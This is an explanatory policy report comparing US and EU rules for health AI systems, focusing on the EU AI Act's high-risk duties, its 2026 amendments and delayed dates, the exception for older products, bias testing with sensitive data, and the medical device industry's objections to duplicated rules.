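The FDA does not review the accuracy of exempt tools, so ONC's argument about overlap does not hold for them. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records are exempt. For these tools, the main remaining federal protection is the nondiscrimination rule, which does not require accuracy. An alert that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in every subgroup might comply with it.

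### What the EU AI Act requires at each stage

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most health AI systems that inform diagnosis or treatment. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" in much the same sense as here.

| Stage | Main duty | Article | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | 9 | Developer |
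| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | 10 | Developer |
| Development | Write technical documentation and make the system record events in logs | 11 and 12 | Developer |
| Validation | Reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, and make the system robust and secure | 15 | Developer |
| Deployment | Give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | 13 | Developer |
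| Deployment | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and assign competent people to do so | 14 and 26 | Developer and deployer |
| Maintenance | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | 72 | Developer |
| Maintenance | Monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months | 26 | Deployer |
| Maintenance | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 73 | Developer |

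Much of the information in the instructions resembles the US source attributes, but the EU also requires developers to have done the work that the information describes. A US developer could mark external validation as unavailable, while an EU developer must show before sale that its system meets the requirements. For most breaches, companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

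Several articles of the EU AI Act address problems that arose in the documented cases. Article 10 requires developers to consider where and in what setting the system will be used, which matters for a model trained in Boston and sold in Madrid. Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to recognise automation bias. Article 15 covers systems whose outputs influence the data they later learn from, as happens when a nurse's calls prevent the attacks that an asthma score predicted.

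The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy and leaves many details to technical standards, which European standards bodies have been slow to finish. Until they do, a developer of an asthma score has to decide which subgroups to test and how large a gap between them is acceptable, then defend those choices to an assessor.

### Medical devices and listed uses

A health AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU device law requires an independent body to assess. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software. The system's purpose may also be listed in Annex III of the Act.

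| | Medical devices | Listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Health examples | X-ray software, retinal screening, most clinical risk scores | Emergency patient triage, eligibility for public health care, risk assessment and pricing of health insurance |
| Original start of duties | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Start after the 2026 amendments | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | No | Yes |
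| Incidents to report under the Act | Breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | All serious incidents |

The last row is shorter for devices because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries and serious malfunctions.

In the United States, the asthma score might not be regulated as a device, because it estimates risk over twelve months from ordinary records and supports a nurse's decision. In the EU, it would probably be a device that needs independent assessment, which would make it a high-risk system.

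The list includes some coverage decisions but may not include all of them. In the WISeR pilot, companies use AI to decide on a public authority's behalf whether to approve treatment. If an EU government ran a similar pilot, the companies' systems would probably be on the list. The entry for private health insurance mentions only risk assessment and pricing, so it might not cover a private insurer's tool for stopping payment.

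### Who can demand an explanation

When a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output, Article 86 gives the affected person a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

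If an emergency department's AI triage software ranks a man with chest pain low and he waits three hours as a result, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets him ask the hospital how the ranking affected his wait. This right applies even if the software is also a medical device, because triage is a listed use. A woman whose cancer was missed by an AI system that reads X-rays would have no such right under Article 86, even if she suffered more harm, because diagnosing disease from X-rays is not a listed use.

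One defence of this distinction is that a patient can ask the doctor to explain a diagnosis. But the doctor may not know why the software labelled the X-ray as normal. EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about significant decisions made entirely by automated means. A doctor's involvement would often prevent the patient from using that right as well.

The man in the example probably could not rely on Article 86 yet. The right depends on which systems count as high-risk, and under the amendments, the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

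### The new dates and the exception for older systems

The European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

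The Commission wanted the dates when the duties begin to depend on when standards and other compliance tools were ready, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates make planning easier, but developers may still lack the standards when the duties begin.

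A developer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. An X-ray product first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting these duties, while a nearly identical one first sold that September would have to meet them all.

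This exception protects hospitals from suddenly losing tools they depend on. It also gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major updates afterward. Avoiding those updates could harm patients if the system's performance drifts and a redesign would correct it. The Act has a rough counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. Developers can make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes in the original one, but a product sold under the exception would not have had an original assessment.

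### Using sensitive data to test for bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which fairness tests require. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. Cuatrecasas explains that it now also covers deployers of high-risk systems who need to detect harmful or discriminatory bias, as well as developers and deployers of other AI systems.

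The use must be "strictly necessary", which means that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The organisation must limit reuse of the data, protect them with up-to-date security measures, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Parliament and the Council rejected it.

A hospital could use Article 4a to check whether an X-ray model misses more disease in one ethnic group. The duty to delete the data protects patients but makes later checks harder. If the developer updates the model two years later, the hospital may have to collect the same data again to see whether the gap has returned.

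Article 4a permits these tests but does not require them. Article 10 separately requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data. A deployer may still be unable to compare groups by ethnicity if patients don't want to share it or if its records have never included it.

### Arguments over duplication, cost and delay

Medical device companies did not want the AI Act to apply to them directly. EU device law already requires them to manage risks, provide clinical evidence, undergo independent assessment and monitor products after sale. MedTech Europe, an industry association, and its allies argued that a second set of rules would duplicate this work. They wanted device law to contain all the requirements, and Parliament at first supported a version of this approach.

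The final amendments keep devices under both the AI Act and device law. According to Taylor Wessing, they allow the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. They also narrow the meaning of "safety component", so software that merely makes a device more convenient or efficient is high-risk only if its failure could endanger someone. Until the Commission uses its new power, companies must meet both sets of rules, though they can combine much of the paperwork.

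The industry's case is strongest where the two laws impose the same duties. A developer gains little from writing two risk-management files about one X-ray system, and the cost could deter small companies or delay a useful product. The case is weaker for duties that device law covers less fully. The AI Act has specific rules on representative data and automation bias, and it requires hospitals to assign competent people to oversee a system, while device law mostly covers manufacturers.

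The dispute continues in a pending revision of EU device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The revision would make device law the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The 2026 amendments made a similar change for machinery. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, developers would deal with one process, but patients could lose protection if the Commission left out some of the AI Act's duties, especially those for hospitals.

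The main argument for delay is that without finished standards, developers cannot prove compliance and assessors cannot check it consistently. Enforcing the rules too early might have led companies to withdraw safe products or spend money on documents that later standards made useless. But the delay postpones the duties to test for bias, keep logs and monitor performance by 12 to 16 months. Hospitals will continue to buy systems during that time, and some of these may never have to meet the new requirements because of the exception for older products.
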